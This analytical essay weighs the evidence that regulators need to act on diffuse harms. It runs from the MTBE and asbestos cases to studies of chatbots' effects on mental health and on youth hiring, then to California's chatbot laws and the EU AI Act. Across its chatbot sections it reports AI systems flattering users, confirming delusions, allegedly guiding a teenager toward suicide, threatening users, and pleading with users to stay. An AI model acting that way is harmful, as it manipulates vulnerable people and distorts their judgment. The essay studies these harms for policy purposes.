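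Santa Monica, California, found the gasoline additive MTBE in its wells in 1995 and closed five of them the following year. In 1999 the US Geological Survey reported contamination in 27% of the groundwater it had examined in cities that used a lot of the additive. The petroleum industry answered that only 1.9% of California's public water systems had measurable levels. Neither figure measured illness. MTBE caused cancer in rats and mice, but nobody had studied whether it did so in humans. California's governor ordered a ban in 1999, and fifteen other states had passed bans by the time McGarity wrote.

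MTBE is a good example of the danger Sunstein describes, but it does not show that removing lead was a mistake. The best-documented damage was the cost of cleaning or replacing water supplies. One group of oil companies tentatively agreed to pay Santa Monica $30 million and to spend more than $200 million on a treatment plant. These are large sums, but leaded petrol had exposed a whole country's children to a poison that lowers IQ. The switch from lead explains only part of MTBE's growth. By the early 2000s, less than 5% of the MTBE produced went into petrol to raise octane. Most was used to meet a 1990 law that required cleaner-burning petrol in the smoggiest cities, where it had benefits including lower benzene emissions.

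McGarity identifies five decisions that, if made differently, could have prevented the crisis or made it much less severe. They include the EPA's decision to allow MTBE in 1979, the limited toxicity tests it required in 1988 and its standards for storage tanks the same year. He concludes that regulators should have been more precautionary. His conclusion is persuasive here because chemists can measure how readily a substance dissolves and breaks down without waiting decades for people to fall ill. Checking a substitute for these properties costs little compared with cleaning up an aquifer. But somebody has to think of the right test, and officials trying to reduce air pollution gave too little thought to water.

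### The asbestos ban that failed in court

Substitutes were also a main issue when the EPA tried to ban asbestos. The agency began work in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies and in 1989 ordered a three-stage phase-out of almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money, at a cost of $450–800 million. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to protect the public adequately "using the least burdensome requirements".

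In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban. Judge Smith, writing for the court, accepted that asbestos is toxic but held that the EPA "bears a heavier burden" when it bans a substance than when it merely regulates it. The agency had compared a total ban with no further regulation, but had not calculated what labels or stricter workplace rules would achieve, so it could not show that milder measures would be inadequate.

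The court was right that the EPA should not have compared a ban only with doing nothing. In the worked example, that comparison would support a ban from *p* = 0.42, although the design limit is better than a ban up to 0.86. This follows from the arithmetic even when a statute does not mention the least burdensome option.

The EPA's totals also hid large differences between products. The average was roughly $2–5 million for each life saved, but for asbestos pipe the agency expected to save about three lives at a cost of $128–227 million, or $43–76 million each. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the ban would prevent, at a much lower cost per life. Smith wrote that the court would have been tempted to uphold this part of the ban if the companies had disputed only those figures. But according to a study the EPA had commissioned, asbestos-free replacement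 brakes might not be safe in older cars, and the agency had not investigated whether they would cause more fatal crashes.

The EPA had also declined to assess whether other substitutes were toxic, though it conceded that making PVC pipe might carry a cancer risk equal to that of making asbestos pipe. "A death is a death," Smith wrote, whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. He required the agency to consider a substitute's dangers only once someone produced credible evidence of them, not to test every possible replacement. This is a sensible way to keep the task manageable.

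The court also fairly criticized the period over which the EPA counted benefits. The agency had counted only the lives it would save before 2000, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and then used the uncounted later lives to justify the expense. Smith accepted that unquantified benefits can decide a close case, but not that they can justify any cost, however high. Counting benefits over a longer period might well have helped the agency's case.

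His procedural demands are harder to defend. He wanted the EPA to start with the mildest option, work up to the strictest, and calculate the costs and benefits of each. Rough estimates are often enough to choose between a label and a ban, and workers keep inhaling asbestos while officials refine the figures. *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1992), a law review note on the case, praises the ruling for preventing wasteful regulation. But according to Rothschild (2024), the agency afterwards stopped using its power to ban chemicals under the Act, and people long regarded the Act as ineffective.

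Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The chemical industry challenged the rule as too strict, while a union and several health groups challenged it as too weak. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026 because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members (Engelhardt 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). This is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman 2026), but the judges did not examine the evidence for it.

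Two months earlier the same court had overturned another rule under the Act, on the solvent methylene chloride. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, reports that the court found the EPA's risk assessment unsupported by substantial evidence. The agency also needs a robust justification to dismiss information that weakens its case. A regulator can therefore still lose in court under the amended Act, even though it no longer has to prove its measure is the least burdensome.

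The D.C. Circuit was more lenient in 2026 about a milder measure, the EPA's designation of PFOA and a related chemical, PFOS, as hazardous substances. The designation helps the EPA make polluters pay for cleanup but does not ban the chemicals. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*, the court held that the law requires only the possibility of substantial danger, provided the risk is "serious and real, not hypothesized". It upheld the designation even though the costs were uncertain. The two courts applied different statutes, so the contrast does not show that judges generally accept weaker evidence for milder measures.

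## The evidence on diffuse harms from AI

To apply the decision rule, regulators need an estimate of how likely a harm is. Researchers have studied two suspected diffuse harms from AI closely enough to attempt an estimate: damage to the mental health of people who confide in chatbots, and a shortage of first jobs for young workers. The strength of the evidence for each depends on whether researchers measured people's exposure, compared exposed people with a suitable group, got the same result more than once and can propose a mechanism.

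### The OpenAI–MIT trial

The best-known trial of chatbots and well-being is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

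People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent with it, so, as in the Melbourne study of social media, people may have used it more because they already felt worse.

On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so something other than ChatGPT may have caused these changes. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

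The random assignment does allow a comparison between versions of the chatbot. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with it. But the voices led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. Because the assignment itself changed how long people used the chatbot, adjusting for time removed some of the protection against confounding that randomisation provides.

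The trial provides little evidence about heavy users, because the average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user spent 28. Most participants had never tried a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

### Companions, flattery and therapy

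A smaller trial had a better comparison group. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, the trial had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. It could easily have missed an effect several times as large as that of leaving Facebook.

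Studies of people who choose to use companion chatbots suggest more harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Chatbots could plausibly displace human company, though the isolation may again have come first. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to attached users, cites several studies linking companions to loneliness and, in a subgroup of users, to deepening dependence. It also cites research in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as much as human contact did.

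A person can both benefit from an AI companion and depend on it. One user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told her companion that it had "helped keep me alive" and that she felt guilty for not spending more time with it. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Users' reports of benefit deserve the same caution as their reports of harm.

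Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for therapy. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, depression had improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more in the Therabot group. Comparisons with waiting lists tend to exaggerate benefits, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety. The trial shows that a chatbot can help, but the result does not carry over to ChatGPT or companion apps.

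Experiments on flattery, like Sharpe's experiment on gambling machines, test a specific feature. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with about 1,600 participants, a flattering model made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering model more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery. The experiments are good evidence of an immediate effect on attitudes, but they were too short to show whether participants' relationships or mental health got worse.

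OpenAI may have better data on this question. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within days. The company could compare users' conversations before, during and after the change, but outsiders would need access to its records to do the same.

### What 0.15% of users can show

In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Australian Psychological Society puts that at 1.2 million people. The same share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Dataconomy. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users.

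The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeated the 0.07% figure in February but put the number of people at about 490,000 rather than the earlier 560,000. The lower number comes from assuming 700 million weekly users instead of 800 million, so it does not mean that fewer users were in crisis.

These figures measure how many distressed people talk to ChatGPT. To learn whether ChatGPT causes the distress, someone would have to know how many of the same people would have been suicidal without it. Two opposite possibilities fit the published number equally well:

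1.1 million already suicidal + 0.1 million made suicidal by ChatGPT = 1.2 million

1.3 million already suicidal − 0.1 million helped by ChatGPT = 1.2 million

A rise in the share would not show whether the model affects users' distress either, because people might have become more willing to confide in a chatbot or OpenAI might have become better at detecting distress. OpenAI could test this with a comparison group, by randomly giving users one of two acceptable versions of the model and comparing how much distress their later conversations showed. It has reported that an update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%, but that figure measures the model's behaviour, not what happened to the users.

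The figures still help in deciding how much care to take with a chatbot. If a million people a week tell it about suicidal thoughts, even a small difference in how well it responds could affect many lives.

### Case reports and lawsuits

Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025) reported on a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, but she had been sleeping very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either could have contributed. The proposed mechanism is that an agreeable chatbot confirms a false belief that a friend would question.

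Doctors would see patients who developed psychosis after using a chatbot even if chatbots were harmless. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from many countries and estimated that about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, ChatGPT's 800 million users would have more than 200,000 new cases a year, many of them in people who had used it recently. Case reports are a good reason to look for an effect and can suggest what to look for, but they cannot show whether the total number of cases has risen.

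Lawsuits have the same limitation. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him towards suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had thought about suicide for years beforehand and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. Seven more suits over suicides and delusions followed that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided what had caused those deaths.

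A chatbot's logs record every word of an exchange, which gives courts an advantage they lacked in Kaley's case against Instagram. A log can prove, for instance, that a chatbot discouraged someone from talking to their parents. That may be enough to show negligence, and it is strong evidence of how the product failed. But like Meta's internal messages, it cannot show how typical the failure was.

The International AI Safety Report concluded that there was "no clear evidence" that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. That is a fair summary of the research, but most of it covers a few weeks of moderate use, so it offers little reassurance about vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

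| Type of study | Main result | Value as evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of chatbots and companions | No clear average harm over three or four weeks | Fairly good for short, light use; very little for heavy use |
| Experiments on flattery | People became surer of themselves and less willing to make up | Good for immediate attitudes; mental health not tested |
| Surveys and follow-up studies of users | Heavy use goes with loneliness and dependence | Weak, because lonely people may use chatbots more |
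| Company usage data | About 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning | None for cause |
| Case reports and lawsuits | Some users became deluded or died after long conversations | Weak for cause and for frequency, but a good reason to investigate |

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The evidence on jobs covers far more people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest:

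0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below their less exposed peers

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is a gap between young workers' employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not the share of jobs that AI has destroyed. Suppose there are 100 young workers in each group, and ten move from exposed jobs to other jobs. The exposed group is then 18% smaller than the other (90 workers against 110), although everyone still has a job. In the payroll data, total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%. Some of those who ended up in less exposed jobs may still have lost a better career.

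The gap comes from reduced hiring, as young people in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. This makes the harm diffuse in the strict sense, because a graduate who gets no reply to an application can rarely find out whether AI was the reason.

Critics proposed other causes as soon as the first version appeared in 2025. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for several alternative explanations.

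| Adjustment | Change in employment at ages 22–25, most exposed relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost nothing in these data, though the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and may fit office jobs poorly. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also changed the estimate little. Adjusting for education lowers it much more, but the data cannot show whether that adjustment is right. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller estimate is better. But AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own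 effect.

The occupations most exposed to AI also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Their relative position has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020, and about 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 or so came after November 2022, when the boom had already faded, so they are hard to explain as a return to normal.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points in a national survey, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The survey gap was not statistically significant. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. ADP's clients include too many large firms to represent the whole economy, so the 19% can't be applied to all young Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators", not causal estimates.

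Other researchers have found similar patterns. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites studies of young workers in the United States and Britain. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum used data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms to compare firms that advertised for staff to introduce AI with firms that did not. AI World reports that junior hiring slowed sharply at the adopting firms from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing.

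### France and Canada

The French results partly match the American ones. *Generative AI*, published by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in October 2026, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

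But fewer French workers were also leaving their jobs, which leaves employers with fewer posts to fill. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Remote work is another possible cause. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate, so comparing occupations can easily confuse the effect of remote work with that of AI.

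In Canada, by contrast, hiring data suggest that AI is not the main cause of the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada compared hiring in the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. According to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI is more likely to replace workers. If AI were the main cause, the second fall should have been larger.

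This is good evidence against a large effect on young Canadians as a whole, but it could miss a smaller one. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, lists American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth among the other pressures on the labour market. If these mainly affected shops, factories and restaurants, they would have reduced hiring in the comparison group and concealed some harm from AI. The Canadian age range also includes teenagers, most of whom are not competing for graduate jobs. The Bank of Canada found signs that the most exposed occupations are harder to enter than in 2019, but called them "only signals".

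Weak hiring is hurting young Canadians. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards' *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to it. An American researcher who looked only at jobs exposed to AI in a similarly weak market would see hiring fall and might blame AI, so a comparison with less exposed jobs is essential.

| Comparison | Can exclude | Leaves open |
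|---|---|---|
| Exposed and less exposed jobs (US, France, Canada) | A slump that affects all young workers equally | Shocks that mainly affect one group of jobs, such as remote work or tariffs |
| Young and experienced workers in the same jobs (US) | Falling demand for the whole occupation | A hiring freeze, which always hurts newcomers most |
| Firms that adopt AI and firms that do not (US, France) | Shocks that affect both kinds of firm equally | Other differences between them, such as overhiring during the pandemic |

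AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American office jobs. The hiring gap has kept widening, is largest where people use AI to automate tasks, and does not appear among older workers in the same occupations. The size of the effect is much less certain, and nobody has shown that it extends to young workers in general.

### Jobs that AI may have protected or created

In the American payroll records, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Employment was also flat or rising where people mainly use AI to support their work, especially among experienced workers. These comparisons have the same weaknesses as the ones that suggest harm, so they are no better at proving that AI created jobs.

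*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms increased both employment and sales after adopting AI. The data predate ChatGPT, and firms that are about to grow may be more likely to invest in AI. The Banque de France (2026) reports that, in a survey across the euro area, manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. But when Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, the firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

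Employers' accounts of past redundancies are even less reliable. DG Trésor, the French treasury, observes that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons.

### Trials on learning and skill

Trials also support a narrower concern, that people learn less when AI does the work for them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils mathematics practice with an ordinary chatbot, a version designed to give hints, or neither. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the unaided group in practice, but 17% lower in a later exam without it. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by much more and largely removed the harm to exam scores.

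Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found something similar among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish the task significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who only had it write the code.

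Both trials measured learning within a short period, so they don't show that AI erodes skills people already have. The evidence that it does is weaker. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported that Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22% afterwards, but other things at the clinics may have changed too.

AI can also improve learning. In a trial at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that physics students learned more in less time with a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. The design of the tool seems to matter more than whether students use AI.

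The table applies the same four tests to each harm.

| Suspected harm | Measured exposure | Comparison group | Repeated result | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and dependence | Yes, in minutes of use | Yes in one small trial; the large trial had no group without a chatbot | Only the link with heavy use, which may not be causal | Chatbots replace human company |
| Psychosis and suicide | Only in individual logs and company data | None | Similar cases, but no study of rates | Chatbots confirm delusions or respond badly to distress |
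| Fewer first jobs | Indirect: mostly what AI could do in a job, not what the employer uses | Yes: other jobs, older workers and other firms | In the US and partly in France, but not in Canada | AI does the routine tasks that employers once gave to beginners |
| Less learning | Yes, assigned at random | Yes | Yes, in two different settings | People practise less when AI supplies the answer |

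## Which evidence standards carry over to AI

The evidence on chatbots and jobs would meet some of the standards regulators have applied to petrol, pesticides and gambling machines, but not others. Researchers disagree about how strict the standard for AI should be.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. While he was still deciding, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that the evidence of the risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". They wanted more research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what older technologies such as search engines already pose. They also proposed a blueprint that would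 match possible discoveries to policies in advance, so that people who disagree about the future could still agree on a response.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Researchers mostly study what they can measure easily. A developer can train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, for example, but subtler prejudice in its word choices is harder to detect. Companies also choose what to publish. After Bing Chat produced threats against users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure, which include most diffuse harms.

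Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay limits on what developers may do, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 objectives. By their count, the United States and the United Kingdom had each fully achieved only one by February 2025, which was to have a government AI institute. The most useful objective for diffuse harms is a duty to monitor and report a system's effects after release. Only the EU had such a duty among the seven jurisdictions they compared.

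The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Bommasani and colleagues also favour transparency and monitoring. By July 2025 Bommasani and a partly different group were arguing that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that governments avoid being "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence", as he put it in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). In arguing this, he conceded much of the case for process rules. But neither group says how much evidence would justify a moderately burdensome measure, such as a time limit, and many decisions about chatbots involve such measures.

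Casper and colleagues also underestimate the downsides of some process rules. They say the main drawback of registering models is extra paperwork, but monitoring users' mental health would require people or software to examine very private conversations.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes a version of the blueprint in which governments and companies agree on restrictions that take effect if a model shows a dangerous capability. This approach suits dangers that a laboratory can test for. For a diffuse harm, the trigger would have to be a measured effect on people, so someone would already have to be measuring that effect.

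### The California report and earlier industries

After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) to advise the state. The report counts predictions, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, on the grounds that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

The historical cases are the internet, tobacco and oil. Researchers warned about weak computer security in the 1970s, but the internet's designers had built it for a small group of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. By then the flaws were hard to remove. Tobacco companies drowned out independent research, and oil companies disputed in public what their own scientists had found. A 1968 report for the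 American Petroleum Institute had already predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise by 25% by 2000.

Bommasani and colleagues caution that AI companies may not have the same motives. A bigger problem is that the danger was real in all three cases, so they show the harm of ignoring a correct warning but not how often warnings turn out to be wrong. They therefore support disclosure rules more strongly than bans, because disclosure rules do little damage after a false alarm. The oil companies' forecasts also relied on well-understood physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a year of conversations with a chatbot affects someone's mood, so a simulation of that would be much weaker evidence.

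### Acting on speculative estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to restrictions based on guesses. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of that chance by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, and nobody could tell which group was more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

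This is a strong objection to banning a product based on a guess. It is weaker for diffuse harms, because researchers can study existing users and compare them with earlier cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI's economic effects are more feasible, and that less drastic measures need less justification. They also make an uncertain forecast when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction.

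Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends counting the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits. It also argues that precaution before release suits AI badly because the risks are hard to identify in advance. This is partly right for diffuse harms, since a laboratory test would not detect a small rise in depression. But a company can release a feature to randomly chosen users first, and a regulator can examine the results before everyone has it.

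### Changing models and unmeasured doses

The researchers who studied lead followed children for years, and the lead stayed the same throughout. AI companies replace their models within months. Suppose a company does so every three months, and one version worsens users' mood by 0.16 standard deviations for as long as they use it. A two-year study would cover eight versions and find an average effect of

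0.16 / 8 = 0.02

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. The harmful version of the model would have been replaced long before they published. They would do better to study a feature that persists across versions, such as flattery, and check that each new model still has it.

Exposure to AI also has no agreed unit. Doctors measure lead in micrograms per decilitre of blood, but an hour with a chatbot may mean fixing code or discussing suicide. If researchers count all minutes alike, and the harmless ones are unrelated to the rest, then

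estimated effect per minute = true effect × (variation in relevant minutes / variation in all minutes)

If half of the variation comes from harmless uses, the study will find only half the true effect. Counting specific events, such as the number of times a chatbot discouraged someone from leaving, would measure the dose better.

Unlike lead in petrol, which had one main purpose, a general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, some of them valuable, so banning it would sacrifice much more than removing one harmful behaviour would. Rules for whole sectors can also be too broad. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of insurance, where AI may decide a claim or merely read a scanned form.

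Researchers are running out of people to compare users with. Those who still avoid chatbots probably differ from users in age, income and attitudes. Some harms also reach non-users. For example, a graduate who has never used a chatbot can lose a job offer because the employer uses one instead. Companies that release features in stages can create new comparison groups, but only if somebody records how people were doing beforehand.

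### Random assignment and replay

In other ways AI is much easier to study than lead. A company can switch a feature off for a random half of its users. With about 157,000 people in each group, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. Random assignment of individuals also suits chatbots better than social media, because one person's conversations mostly don't affect their friends' apps. It doesn't work for measuring effects on jobs, since the people who lose out may never have used the product.

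Engineers can also replay a recorded conversation to two versions of a model and compare the replies, whereas a toxicologist cannot rerun a population's year without the chemical. But a replay is reliable only for the next reply, because a different answer would have led the user to write something else. It tests the chatbot's behavior, but finding out what happens to the user still requires a trial.

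Company data have gaps too. Server logs record when people type, but not whether they sleep badly or have stopped seeing friends. The worst harm may also be among people who have left the app. A regulator therefore has to specify which outcomes the company must measure and require it to follow up with users who leave.

### The mechanism in the model and the mechanism in the user

With chemicals, "mechanism" usually means what happens in the body. With AI, one mechanism inside the model produces a chatbot's behaviour, and another in the user or in society leads from that behaviour to harm.

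The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, traces flattery by AI models to the later stages of training, when developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the model becomes more agreeable. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, can add evidence about how a model produces flattery. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to flattery in two small models. When they strengthened these patterns, the replies became more flattering.

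A chatbot's internal activity can explain why it flatters users but cannot show how the flattery affects them, just as a complete description of a lead compound would not show what it does to a child's IQ. A user may recognise the flattery and laugh, or may come to prefer the chatbot to a friend who argues back. A model might predict how users will react, but somebody would still have to check the prediction against real users.

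As with lead, a regulator can establish that a model causes harm without understanding the mechanism. Understanding it helps engineers fix the harmful behaviour and judge whether it will return in the next version.

### The thresholds in current AI law

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour by manipulating them or exploiting their age, disability or social situation, if this causes or is "reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

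The phrase "reasonably likely" makes the Act's test similar to an endangerment standard, since the harm need not have happened yet. But a regulator must also show that the system distorted people's behaviour, and the word "significant" may exclude a slight effect on each of many users. The Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, which helps regulators with products that people use every day. It is less clear whether small harms to different people can add up to a significant one.

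California's first law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if users might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. None of these duties depends on proof that chatbots cause harm, but a person who sues must have suffered an "injury in fact" because the company broke the law.

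From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. The report may include only that count and a description of the company's procedures. Without the number of users, nobody can calculate a referral rate from the report, so a doubled count could simply mean that the app had twice as many users.

A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have barred minors from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2025. Users can push many language models into saying such things, so the bill might have amounted to a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

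On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, a compromise named after Adam Raine and supported by OpenAI (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The new law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027, but California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old rules may lapse six months before the new ones start.

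Under SB 1119, a company must assess and reasonably reduce any "reasonably foreseeable" risk of certain harms to children. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". This wording is a poor fit for diffuse harms because it may exclude both a slight effect on most children and a serious effect on an unusually vulnerable few. According to the Assembly committee, a June draft would have required companies to consider "empirical data from actual use". The final text instead calls for the results of any evaluations and an account of the methods, including the benchmarks consulted. Benchmarks usually test a model's answers, so a company might comply without learning anything about children's sleep or mood.

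SB 1119 is much stronger where it names specific behaviours. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively or discouraging them from taking breaks. By default, a child may use a company's companion chatbots for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. The state doesn't have to prove that breaking these rules hurt anyone, because legislators have already judged, on incomplete evidence, that it is harmful. In analysing a companion bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that the full effects of turning to chatbots instead of people "are unknown". No study could justify exactly two hours, just as none could justify Britain's £2 stake, but parents can change the time limit.

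### A chatbot that asks its user to stay

Suppose a companion app with 10 million adult users changes its chatbot so that when someone says goodbye, it replies that it will miss them and asks them to stay. A regulator suspects that this makes people lose sleep and makes some of them depressed. The example is invented, but Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found manipulative replies to goodbyes in several popular companion apps, and showed in experiments that such replies kept people chatting.

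The regulator starts with what the law requires it to prove. If the users were children in California, from July 2027 it would only have to show that the company had not taken reasonable measures to prevent these pleas. SB 243 has no such rule for adults. Under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the regulator would need to show manipulation, distorted behaviour and a reasonable likelihood of significant harm.

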